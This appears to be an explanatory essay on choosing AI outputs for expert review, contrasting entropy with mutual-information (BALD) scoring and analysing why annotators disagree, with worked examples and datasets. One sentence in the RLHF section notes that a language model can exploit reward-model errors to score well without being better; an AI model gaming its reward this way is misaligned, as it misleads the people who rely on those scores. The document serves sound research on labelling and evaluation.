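# Separating genuine ambiguity from model ignorance when choosing AI outputs for expert review

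## Why uncertain outputs are often the wrong ones to review

In expert review of AI outputs, a qualified person judges something an AI system has produced. For example, a physician reads a drafted answer about a drug interaction, a mathematician checks a proof, or a lawyer reviews a contract clause. The judgment is then used either as a label to train a model or to decide whether anyone should use the output. Experts are slow and expensive, while a language model can produce millions of words, so experts can judge only a small share of its output. A common way to choose that share is to send them the outputs on which the model's predictions are least certain.

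Expert review of an uncertain output helps when the model has not learned to judge outputs of that type, because the expert's label supplies what is missing. But the output may instead be ambiguous, because the prompt left open what the user wanted or because competent judges differ about the answer. Experts then disagree too, and a label from one of them adds little. A selection rule that ranks outputs only by how uncertain the prediction is does not distinguish these cases, and it does not limit how much of the review budget goes to ambiguous outputs.

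### From human judgments to a reward model

Many of these labels are used to train a reward model, which learns from human judgments to score outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers take a language model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on good answers written by people. They then show annotators two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better, since comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. An annotator is anyone who labels outputs, whether a paid non-specialist from "the crowd" or an expert in the field. Developers train the reward model on these comparisons, then use its scores to train the language model further. The language model can learn to exploit errors in the reward model, producing responses that score well but are no better.

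The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives response A the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the percentages.

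The formula also assumes that all annotators share one underlying reward and that their choices differ only by chance. Suppose instead that half the annotators favour A by three points and the other half favour B by three points. A wins half the time overall, so the best-fitting difference in score is zero. The reward model then treats A and B as equally good, though no annotator thinks so. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring such differences can bias the estimated reward and leave the resulting model poorly matched to the people it was meant to serve.

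### Sending whatever is least certain

Active learning means choosing which items to label so that a model learns more from fewer labels. In *Active Learning Literature Survey*, Settles (2010) motivates this by noting that marking up speech word by word can take ten times as long as the recording, and that labelling mentions of genes and diseases in biomedical text usually requires biologists with doctorates. In the common version of the method, a developer trains a model on a few labelled items, scores a large unlabelled pool, asks people to label the top-scoring items, retrains, and repeats. The scoring formula is the selection rule, or acquisition function in the technical literature.

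The simplest rules pick the items whose label the model predicts with least confidence, and the most popular measure of that is probably predictive entropy. Entropy describes how spread out a set of probabilities is. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit, the most that two outcomes allow. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. For a model that predicts labels with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ the formula is

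$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

With only two possible labels, ranking by entropy amounts to picking the items whose predicted probability lies nearest 0.5.

Choosing which examples to label by the model's uncertainty has worked well in some cases. Settles illustrates it with 400 artificial points in two overlapping clusters. A classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen labels reached 70% accuracy, and one trained on 30 labels chosen by uncertainty reached 90%. On a real task, sorting online posts about baseball from posts about hockey, accuracy after 30 labels was 73% with random selection and 81% with selection by uncertainty.

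Hardly any items in these pools are ambiguous, though. The centres of the two artificial clusters lie four standard deviations apart, so the best possible dividing line misplaces only about 2% of points. A reader who knows baseball and hockey can nearly always tell which sport a post is about. An uncertain prediction in such pools is therefore almost always due to something the model hasn't learned, so selecting items by entropy works well.

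Researchers have applied the same rules to comparisons of language-model responses, where that condition is much less safe to assume. *CoAct* (2026), which proposes a new way to select comparisons for human labelling, lists the standard alternatives: random choice, the prompts with the highest entropy, the response pairs with the lowest certainty under the Bradley-Terry model, and a combination of the last two. Low certainty under Bradley-Terry means a predicted preference close to 50/50, which is also what the model should predict when annotators are evenly split.

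### Two outputs at fifty-fifty

Suppose a language model produces two outputs, a poem and an invalid proof step whose error takes some training to spot. A second model predicts a 50% chance that a qualified judge would approve each one. The entropy is 1 bit in both cases, so the selection rule ranks them equally.

Any mathematician would reject the proof step. Among poets, and among mathematicians for that matter, half would approve the poem and half would not.

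The difference becomes exact once the prediction faces the true probabilities. The usual training loss for such predictions, cross-entropy, splits into two parts, as Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, set out:

$$\text{loss} = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution of labels and $q$ is the model's prediction. Learning cannot reduce $H(p)$, the entropy of the true distribution. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction is from the true distribution and is zero for a perfect model. Both outputs currently have an expected log loss of 1 bit. Learning can remove all of that loss for the proof step, whose true entropy is zero, whereas the poem's true entropy is 1 bit and its prediction is already perfect.

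If the developer buys one label for each, the mathematician's "invalid" moves the prediction towards the truth, probably for similar steps in other proofs as well. The poet's "good" records one person's taste. If training on it raises the prediction for the poem from 50% to 80%, the model gets worse, because its expected loss on the next poet's verdict rises from 1 bit to about 1.32.

Epistemic uncertainty, or model ignorance, comes from what the model has not learned, and more labels could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is what remains however much the model learns from the same kind of input and label. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the Swahili word *kichwa*. Someone who speaks no Swahili would put the odds at 50/50 both for whether the coin will land heads or tails and for whether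 the word means head or tail, but only the word's meaning can be looked up. The paper also shows how averaging hides this difference. A person who is certain that a coin is fair predicts heads with probability 1/2, and so does a person who considers every possible bias of the coin equally likely. Entropy is calculated only from that average, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. A score that does distinguish them must use the separate possibilities, for instance the predictions of several trained models, whose disagreement the mutual-information score measures.

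Comparisons that a model predicts at fifty-fifty are the most informative to review only while the reward being estimated is still poorly known. Under the Bradley-Terry model, as Liu and colleagues show for a simple reward model, the information in a comparison is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that one response wins. This is 0.25 at an even split and only 0.09 at 90/10, which is a good reason to ask about even splits at first. But this reasoning treats each label as a noisy reading of one shared reward. Once a few dozen poets have split evenly over poems of one type, another vote barely changes the estimate. Methods from experimental design keep a running total of the information already collected, so they can discount such a comparison. A plain entropy ranking doesn't, so a poem of this type stays at the top of the review list for as long as the model correctly predicts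 an even split.

Whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on the output, who judges it, and what information they have. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the case of two groups of points that overlap when described by a single measurement but separate cleanly when a second is added. The second measurement removes the aleatoric uncertainty in the overlap, though the richer description takes more data to learn. Similarly, much of the poets' disagreement may disappear if they learn that the customer wanted a comic verse for a child's birthday. Conversely, people without mathematical training may give nearly random verdicts on the proof step. For a model trained on those verdicts, the uncertainty about the proof step would be aleatoric, as it is for the poem. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty together, recommends collecting more labels where epistemic uncertainty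 dominates and gathering more information about each item where aleatoric uncertainty does.

### Does separating them pay?

Separating ambiguity from ignorance does help when the true probabilities are known. Khorasani and colleagues created this situation by training one image generator per category on real photographs, using a type of generator that allows the exact probability of each category to be computed for any generated image. They could therefore measure a classifier's ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, directly. On small images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, they compared three ways of choosing images to label. With the same number of labels, choosing by exact epistemic uncertainty improved accuracy 1.6 times as much as choosing by entropy, and it needed 47.8% fewer labels to reach the same middling level of performance. Nobody has exact probabilities for real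 outputs, so these results are an upper limit on how much the distinction could help.

The results are much less clear when uncertainty has to be estimated. *probly* (2026), which describes a software package for measuring uncertainty, reports active-learning tests in which total uncertainty (aleatoric plus epistemic) did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty alone. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the best rule was margin sampling, which picks items whose two most likely labels have nearly equal probability. A reasonable guess, given in the paper, is that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the border between categories and that labels there help to place the border.

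These results suggest that a poor estimate of model ignorance can lead to worse selections than plain entropy, so swapping one score for another may not bring a quick improvement. They don't show that entropy works for contested outputs, because benchmarks of this type record one label per item and score the model on matching it, while a poem that poets disagree about has no such label.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared a two-stage uncertainty rule with random selection, at equal budgets, for training a modern language model directly on preference comparisons, and found random selection hard to beat. A strong pretrained model may already supply such a rich pool of candidate responses that a random draw from it is quite informative. Developers planning a more elaborate selection method should therefore spend part of the budget on a random sample to check whether the method helps.

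### Three reasons to ask an expert

How much ambiguity matters depends on the purpose of the review. People ask experts to judge outputs for at least three purposes, and each calls for selecting different outputs.

One reason to have an expert label an output is to teach the model. The label's value then depends on how much it improves the model on outputs the expert will never see. Labelling a proof step the model doesn't know how to judge is therefore more useful than labelling a poem whose quality is a matter of taste. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) argue that even epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's ignorance, should count only when it could change the predicted label. If every plausible version of the model already favours "invalid", some at 70% and some at 95%, a label adds little. In their tests on small image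 collections, models learned fastest when a score based on this idea chose which images to label.

Another purpose of review is to catch errors before anyone uses the output. For this purpose, the source of the uncertainty hardly matters for the ranking. Suppose a system drafts two medical answers, each with a 30% chance of being wrong, one because the model has seen little about a new drug and the other because the patient's scan is inconclusive. A physician should see both. Hofman and colleagues prove that when a system may withhold some predictions, ranking outputs by expected loss keeps the average loss on the released ones as low as possible at every level of withholding. Expected loss here is the same as total uncertainty measured with that loss. The first output released counts toward the average at every level, the second at every level but the strictest, and so on, so the outputs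 released first should have the least expected loss. The theorem does not account for stakes, which a hospital would want to add, since a 5% chance of a fatal dose deserves attention before a 40% chance of a clumsy sentence.

The physician still handles the two answers differently. She can correct the drug answer immediately. For the scan, she may order another test or tell the patient that the result is unclear. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the kind of uncertainty may not matter to someone who must decide at once, but it does matter to someone who can decline to decide, wait or find out more.

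The third purpose is to set policy, and it reverses the preference for teachable items. For example, physicians disagree about whether an assistant should give a blunt prognosis to a patient who asks for one, for reasons that more training would not remove. Anyone writing a rule for the assistant needs cases like this, with several physicians reviewing each one and giving their reasons. The proof step would waste the panel's time on these cases. Liu and colleagues describe the underlying choice in statistical terms, where the target could be an average preference, a subgroup's preference, each user's personal preference, or a compromise that holds up across groups. Collecting more labels does not determine which target to use.

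A single queue sorted by entropy serves none of the three purposes well, and mixing them can do harm. The prognosis question is near 50/50, so it goes to the top of the queue and then to whichever physician is free. If her one answer is then used to train the reward model as an ordinary label, the assistant starts to learn a policy on prognosis that nobody decided on.

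## Why people disagree about an output

Entropy does not show why judges would disagree about an output, and each cause of disagreement has its own remedy. A second annotator can catch a careless label, a specialist can correct a judge who lacked the relevant knowledge, and a user can clarify a vague request. Developers should therefore sort disagreements by cause before deciding which to send to an expert.

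One common scheme sorts disagreements into only two categories. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" for disagreement that comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, which a better procedure can remove, and "signal" for disagreement that arises when annotators must draw on their own beliefs and experience. The same set of labels can contain both, and *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) points out that much of the research on label variation overlooks this. Two categories are also too few for choosing a reviewer, because a misclick and a missed error in a proof are both noise, but only the missed error calls for a mathematician.

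### How often annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied disagreement about answers to open-ended requests, most of which came from real users of chat assistants. They used two collections of response pairs, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and released the individual labels for both. The public versions had included only combined verdicts.

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each compared by four annotators. They pick the response they prefer or declare a tie, and mark each preference as slight or significant. Two of the four hold a graduate degree in the relevant field and two are ordinary crowdworkers, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on preference strength that uses the same data. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five crowdworkers rate the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues turned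 these ratings into preferences by subtracting one from the other, counting a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

A pair of responses counts as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one of them significantly preferred one response. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. HelpSteer2 therefore has a smaller share of diverging pairs, but a larger share of those involve strong preferences on both sides.

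Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is also low for both datasets. It compares how often two annotators agree, $p_o$, with how often they would agree by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Two annotators who agree on 80% of items, when chance alone would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.6. Zhang and colleagues used a weighted version, which penalises large gaps between labels more than small ones, and got 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Both scores are below 0.41, where "moderate" agreement starts on the conventional scale, which is also used in *RDMA* (2025), a paper on finding rare diseases in medical records.

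A better procedure can raise agreement, but filtering the ratings can too, which makes a higher kappa hard to interpret. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) began with a weighted kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness ratings. They clarified the guidelines for awkward cases, such as how to rate an answer when the prompt itself is unclear, and their contractor removed the labels of annotators it did not trust. They also collected up to five ratings per sample and kept only the three that agreed most, which raises kappa whatever the cause of the disagreement. Kappa rose to 0.706 after these changes. They then dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose ratings were still more than two points apart, and kappa reached 0.791. In all, about half of the annotations were left out of the published dataset. Some of those were surely careless, but others probably recorded real differences of opinion,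 a possibility Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and the filtering doesn't distinguish between the two.

### What the disagreements are about

Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes, grouped into four classes. Each figure below is the share of diverging pairs that showed that cause.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
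|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and other errors | 14% | 24% |

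The most common cause of disagreement is length. For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators had to choose between an answer of 356 words and one of 53. People also disagree when a request is underspecified, as with "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request, and database expertise would not reveal which one the user had in mind.

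People can disagree about the same pair of responses for more than one reason. The percentages add up to about 160 in each dataset, so the average pair received 1.6 labels. Part of the overlap comes from the refusal categories, since two responses that both decline on safety grounds fit two of them. The mix of causes also depends on where the prompts come from. MultiPref includes prompts from a collection designed to test harmlessness, whereas HelpSteer2 draws mostly on conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share, and the HelpSteer2 guidelines told annotators to flag unsafe content. Developers cannot assume that either set of percentages applies to their own product.

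An expert is most likely to help with the error category, which covers mistakes in the responses that annotators may miss or weigh differently. In one HelpSteer2 pair, the user wanted an algorithm for finding a generator of a multiplicative group, and one response offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers. A mathematician would reject that answer at once. On these figures, about one diverging pair in seven in MultiPref and one in four in HelpSteer2 contains a mistake. In the rest, annotators disagree over style, refusals or the meaning of the request. Yet ordinary reward models trained on these labels still score one response clearly higher on diverging pairs.

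Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not annotator error, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites them for the claim that fewer than 25% of the disagreements are pure annotation error. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the taxonomy has no category for careless labels. The researchers looked for a sensible reason behind each split, and they could nearly always find one because any two responses differ in length or format. If an annotator clicked at random on the necklace question, the taxonomy would treat the resulting split as a disagreement about verbosity. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites an experiment in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If that rate holds for preference comparisons, random labels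 account for a good part of the disagreement that the taxonomy attributes to taste.

### How reliably people can name the cause

Sorting by cause only helps if people can do it consistently. Three members of the team independently assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their kappa, which counted only identical lists of causes as agreement, was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic set up to give partial credit for overlapping lists, was 0.68 and 0.62. If they would give identical lists by chance 10% of the time, a kappa of 0.59 would mean they gave identical lists for about 63% of pairs.

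That is modest agreement for people who had written the categories themselves, and it limits how well anyone can check an automatic sorter. A program that sorted as well as one of these researchers would appear wrong on more than a third of pairs when graded against another's answers. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on why comments are toxic in context, reports the same problem with a simpler scheme, which sorted disagreements into errors, disagreements in name only, disagreements that followed from an earlier one, and the rest. Individual disagreements were hard to categorize because several judgments about one comment often depended on each other.

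An automatic sort for expert review could use fewer categories, however. It would not need to separate differences in verbosity from differences in format, because neither needs an expert. It would need to flag pairs whose responses contain an error that an expert could identify. People may well agree more often about whether such an error is present than about the full list of categories, although Zhang and colleagues do not report agreement for single categories.

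Another option is to collect reasons along with labels. *EVADE* (2025) describes VariErr NLI, a dataset in which annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another and explain their choice. In a second round, annotators judge whether each explanation supports its label. A label is probably an error if its explanation fails this check. Sound explanations for two different labels on the same pair of sentences suggest that a sentence has more than one reading.

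Asking annotators for their reasons takes extra time, and people often misreport how they reached a decision. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, instead infer each annotator's rules from labels alone. They fit a short list of conditions for every annotator, such as "the user makes a false claim and the assistant changes the subject", and compare the lists. Using 350 chatbot conversations, each with safety labels from 123 people, they compared each person's rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. Some annotators had marked a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, even though the task was to judge only the assistant's reply, so they needed clearer instructions. Others had objected when the assistant deflected a harmful remark without challenging it, which exposed a gap in the written policy.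 The inferred rules are approximate, and in tests on labels from language models they predicted between 71% and 83% of new labels correctly. The method also needs many labels from each annotator, which a small expert panel is unlikely to supply.

### Telling careless annotators from groups that differ

Patterns across many items can also distinguish carelessness from a real difference of view. If one annotator's unusual answers match nobody else's, carelessness is a likely explanation. If they match those of others with a similar background, the group probably sees those items differently. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) builds a statistical model on this idea.

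Their starting point was MACE, a model from 2013 that estimates the correct label for each item and the reliability of each annotator at the same time. MACE assumes one correct label per item. NUTMEG allows one per group, and it assumes that labels arise as follows:

1. Each group of annotators has its own true label for each item. Two groups may have the same label or different ones.
2. Each annotator $j$ has a competence $\theta_j$, the probability that they make a proper judgment on any given item.
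3. An annotator who makes a proper judgment gives their group's true label.
4. An annotator who does not picks a label out of habit, with probabilities $\xi_j$, and matches the group's label only by luck.

The probability that annotator $j$ from group $k$ gives item $i$ the label $a$ is therefore

$$P(A_{ij} = a) = \theta_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[a = T_{ik}] + (1 - \theta_j)\,\xi_j(a)$$

where $T_{ik}$ is the group's true label and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Only the labels and the group memberships are visible. The fitting procedure works backwards from them to the competences, habits and true labels that best explain the data.

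If annotators label emails polite or impolite, and pick either label with equal probability when careless, an annotator with a competence of 0.9 gives the group's label 95% of the time, and one with a competence of 0.2 gives it 60% of the time. If two members of a group, both with a competence of 0.9, call an email impolite, the odds are 361 to 1 that the group regards it as impolite, assuming both labels were equally likely beforehand. A single "impolite" from the annotator with a competence of 0.2 gives odds of only 1.5 to 1. This calculation does not use the majority's opinion, so a small group of reliable annotators can keep its own label. MACE would tend to treat the same labels as mistakes and lower its estimates of those annotators' competence.

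Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated labels, where they knew the truth. They simulated 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and 500 items with five labels each. They varied the share of items the groups disagreed on, from none to all, and the average rate of careless labelling, from 0 to 25%. MACE, majority voting and three other standard methods recovered the majority's labels well, but they did worse on the minority's labels as the groups diverged. NUTMEG recovered both, and its accuracy on the minority's labels fell by only about 4% on average as carelessness rose over that range. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

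The simulation followed the model's own assumptions, so these results are a best case. Even so, NUTMEG needed more labels per item when the minority group was smaller. Five were enough for 92% accuracy on the minority's labels when it made up 30% of annotators, but the same accuracy required more than 15 when it made up 10%. NUTMEG also overestimated how often the groups differed when they rarely did, so a developer using it on mostly uncontroversial outputs could set aside too many as contested.

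NUTMEG had mixed results on real labels. Ivey and colleagues used it to clean politeness and offensiveness ratings, grouping annotators by gender, age, race or education, and trained a classifier to predict each group's labels. For politeness, this classifier predicted new annotators' ratings more closely than classifiers trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or the raw ratings. For offensiveness, the choice of method made no significant difference. When the researchers read the offensiveness items, they found that people disagreed for reasons unrelated to these groups, such as whether an encouraging remark with a swear word is offensive.

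NUTMEG assumes that careful members of a group always agree, which limits its use for expert review. If two careful poets in the same group prefer different poems, it must treat at least one of them as careless, so a developer who used it on matters of taste could end up dismissing good annotators. Better groups might help. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how much they agree with each other rather than by demographic category, although Ivey and colleagues did not test NUTMEG with inferred groups. A developer can also check beforehand whether a single truth is a sensible assumption. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical diagnostic for whether a shared truth or one that varies from person to person better describes a labelling task.

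### Who could settle each disagreement

The cause of a disagreement determines who could settle it. For careless labels, an ordinary second opinion is usually enough. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) describes a project in which two annotators labelled each comment about Bangladesh's July Uprising, a senior validator decided when they differed, and a small panel handled the cases that remained difficult. The project also mixed in items with known answers, at a rate of 2%, to catch annotators whose work had become less accurate. It kept the original labels and the validator's decision, so researchers can still study the disagreements.

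Annotators disagree about many pairs of outputs for more than one reason, so settling one disagreement may leave another. For example, a mathematician can reject the Sieve of Eratosthenes as an answer, but annotators may still disagree about how long the correct answer should be. Only the error justifies expert time, so the instructions should ask the expert about the error rather than for an overall preference.

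An unclear rule is often hard to separate from a difference in values. As Oesterling and colleagues note, a policy against "offensive language" leaves open whether an assistant may quote such language for teaching. Filling that gap means choosing whose idea of harm the assistant will follow, even though it looks like editing. That decision belongs to the policy owner, the person or team responsible for the assistant's rules. An expert can inform it but has no special authority to make it.

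| Cause | Example | Who could settle it | What they would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless label | An annotator clicks on the wrong response | A second annotator | Label the item again |
| Missing knowledge | A crowdworker accepts an invalid proof step | An expert | Identify the error |
| Underspecified prompt | A request to act as a database server | The user | Explain which reading they meant |
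| Taste | Two competent poems on the same subject | The user, for their own request only | Choose the one they like |
| Values | How blunt a prognosis should be | A policy owner | Set a rule and give reasons for it |
| Unsettled fact | The effects of 20 years on a drug that is two years old | Nobody yet | Wait for evidence; until then, an expert can confirm that the question is open |

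## Scoring model ignorance by mutual information

It usually takes several labels to find out why people disagree about an output, and developers can't collect that many for each of a million outputs. They need a way to rank outputs before anyone has judged them. The mutual-information score compares the predictions of several models trained on the same task to estimate how much of the uncertainty about an output comes from model ignorance. If the models make confident but conflicting predictions, the labels collected so far leave the answer open, and another label would help show which models are right. If every model predicts fifty-fifty, another label would change little.

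### Deriving the score

The score comes from Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. They begin with the model's parameters, $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts. Many settings of the parameters fit the labels collected so far, $D$, some better than others, which gives a probability distribution over settings. The entropy of this distribution, $H[\theta \mid D]$, measures how much the labels leave undecided. The best item $x$ to label next is the one whose label $y$ should reduce that entropy the most:

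$$\text{score}(x) = H[\theta \mid D] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[\theta \mid y, x, D]\big]$$

Nobody knows the label in advance, so the second term averages over the possible labels, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

Computing this directly is infeasible for a large language model, because the entropy of a distribution over what may be billions of parameters is intractable. The formula also requires a separate model update for every possible label of every candidate, so ranking 100,000 response pairs with two possible verdicts each would take 200,000 updates.

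Houlsby and colleagues get around both problems by using a symmetry. The formula above is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, and mutual information is the same in both directions. What the label reveals about the parameters equals what the parameters reveal about the label, since both are equal to $H(\theta) + H(y) - H(\theta, y)$. The score can therefore take this form:

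$$\text{score}(x) = H[y \mid x, D] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big]$$

The first term is the predictive entropy, which is the entropy of the average prediction over all plausible parameter settings. The second is the average entropy of each setting's own prediction. Every entropy is now over the label, which often has only two possible values, and the calculation needs no retraining. Houlsby and colleagues named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, so much of the literature calls the score BALD.

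In practice, an ensemble of a few trained models stands in for the distribution over parameters. If $K$ members predict approval with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, the score is

$$h\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k h(p_k), \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

### A worked example

An ensemble of four reward models predicts the probability that a qualified judge would approve each of the two earlier examples, the poem that divides poets and the invalid proof step that any mathematician would reject. The table also includes another proof step and an essay.

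| Output | Four predictions | Entropy of the average | Average member entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Proof step A | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 | 0.286 | 0.714 |
| Proof step B | 0.95, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.849 | 0.286 | 0.562 |
| Essay | 0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 |

The average prediction is 0.5 for each of the poem, proof step A and the essay, so entropy ranks them equally, above proof step B. Mutual information ranks both proof steps above the essay and scores the poem zero.

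The claim that the score is the information a label gives about the models can be checked with Bayes' rule. Suppose the four members are equally plausible before anyone labels proof step A, so the uncertainty about which member is right is 2 bits. Two members gave "invalid" a probability of 0.05 and two gave it 0.95. If a mathematician calls the step invalid, the members' own probabilities change from 0.25 each to 0.025, 0.025, 0.475 and 0.475. The entropy falls to 1.286 bits, and the drop of 0.714 bits equals the score. A verdict of "valid" would favour the other two members and produce the same drop. For the poem, every member gave both verdicts a probability of 0.5, so a poet's verdict leaves the members equally plausible and the uncertainty at 2 bits.

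Houlsby and colleagues also explain why selection by entropy alone came to seem reasonable. Statisticians had proposed it for measurements whose noise is the same everywhere, where the second term is the same for every item and leaving it out doesn't change the ranking. But the noise in judgments of AI outputs varies, from near zero for a proof step to large for a poem. In small demonstrations that Houlsby and colleagues cite, selection by entropy repeatedly chose points near the dividing line between categories or in noisy regions.

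A score of zero means only that the members agree. If all four predicted a 95% chance of approval for an invalid proof step, the score would be zero and the ensemble would be wrong. Disagreement can partly reflect genuine ambiguity, because members can differ on a contested output when each has learned from a few verdicts by different judges.

### Scoring comparisons

Reward models learn mostly from comparisons, and Houlsby and colleagues extended the score to these. They treat a pair of items as a single input and the preference as its label, with a probability that depends only on the difference between the items' hidden values. Their formula uses a normal curve and the Bradley-Terry model uses a logistic one, but the procedure is otherwise the same. Each member computes the difference in reward between the two responses and converts it to a probability, and the score is calculated from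 these probabilities as before. Under Bradley-Terry, the predictions for proof step A correspond to two members favouring one response by 2.94 points and two favouring the other by the same amount.

The score is valid only if each model's rewards are converted to a probability before averaging. Suppose one reward model favours response A by 6 points and another rates the two responses equally. Their probabilities for A are 0.998 and 0.5, which average to 0.749 and give a score of 0.30. Averaging the rewards first gives a lead of 3 points, a probability of 0.953 and a score of −0.24, which is meaningless because mutual information is never negative.

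Some systems use the standard deviation of the members' rewards as a simpler measure of ignorance, which can give a different ranking. Two members with leads of −2 and +2 points differ by 4 points, as do two with leads of 6 and 10. But the first pair predicts that an annotator would choose different responses, and its mutual-information score is 0.47. The second pair predicts the same choice with near-certainty, and its score is about 0.001.

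### Building the ensemble

Selection by this score follows the usual active-learning loop, except that the developer trains an ensemble in each round instead of a single model. The most direct way to build the ensemble is to train the same model several times from different random starting points, or seeds. That takes a lot of compute for a language model, so most developers would use a method that needs less. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares uncertainty methods for reward models, covers four of these. One freezes a language model, uses it to turn each response into a list of numbers called an embedding, and trains many small networks, or heads, to convert the embedding into a reward. The paper used 20 heads with two layers of 128 units each. Another trains several low-rank adapters (eight in the paper), which are small sets of extra weights that change all the layers of the model.

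Dropout needs only one trained model. It switches off a random selection of units, so leaving it on during prediction gives a slightly different model on each pass. *RewardUQ* used 20 such passes as the ensemble. The last option is a single linear head with a formula for its uncertainty, based on how well the comparisons collected so far cover the direction of a new response's embedding. In the simplified version that the paper tests, the formula does not depend on how annotators voted.

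Heads trained on the same data tend to converge, which makes their disagreement less reliable, so training penalises each head for moving far from its random starting weights. Only the difference between two outputs' rewards affects the predicted preference, so one head may rate everything five points higher than another. This inflates the standard deviation of the rewards even when the heads agree about preferences, so training also pulls the rewards towards zero. Such a shift doesn't affect the mutual-information score, which uses only the differences.

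### Why the top-ranked items repeat one another

Houlsby and colleagues choose one item at a time, but reviewers rarely work that way. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, give the example of a specialist who labels one MRI scan, after which everyone waits for the model to retrain before requesting another label. In practice developers collect labels in batches, and the obvious method is to pick the items with the highest scores.

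The scores don't account for overlap between similar items. If proof step A scores 0.714 bits, a copy with the variables renamed will score about the same, but once a mathematician has rejected one, reviewing the other adds little information. Ten copies have a total score of 7.14 bits, although there are only 2 bits of uncertainty about which of the four members is right. Reviewing the copies can't resolve all 2 bits, because it can only show which pair of members is right, not which member within the pair.

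BatchBALD scores the batch as a whole. It measures the information that all the labels together give about the parameters:

$$H[y_1, \dots, y_b \mid D] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[y_1, \dots, y_b \mid \theta]\big]$$

For proof step A and its copy, this comes to 0.880 bits, so the copy adds only 0.167. Suppose the ensemble divides differently over proof step C, with the first and third members at 0.95 and the second and fourth at 0.05. C also scores 0.714 on its own, but A and C together give 1.427 bits, because the two labels resolve different disagreements within the ensemble. Ranking by individual scores would tie C with the copy.

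Checking every possible batch would take far too long, so Kirsch and colleagues build the batch one item at a time. They start with the highest-scoring item, then repeatedly add the item that raises the joint score most. Each further item adds less the more the batch already contains, so the resulting batch always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the highest joint score possible for a batch of that size.

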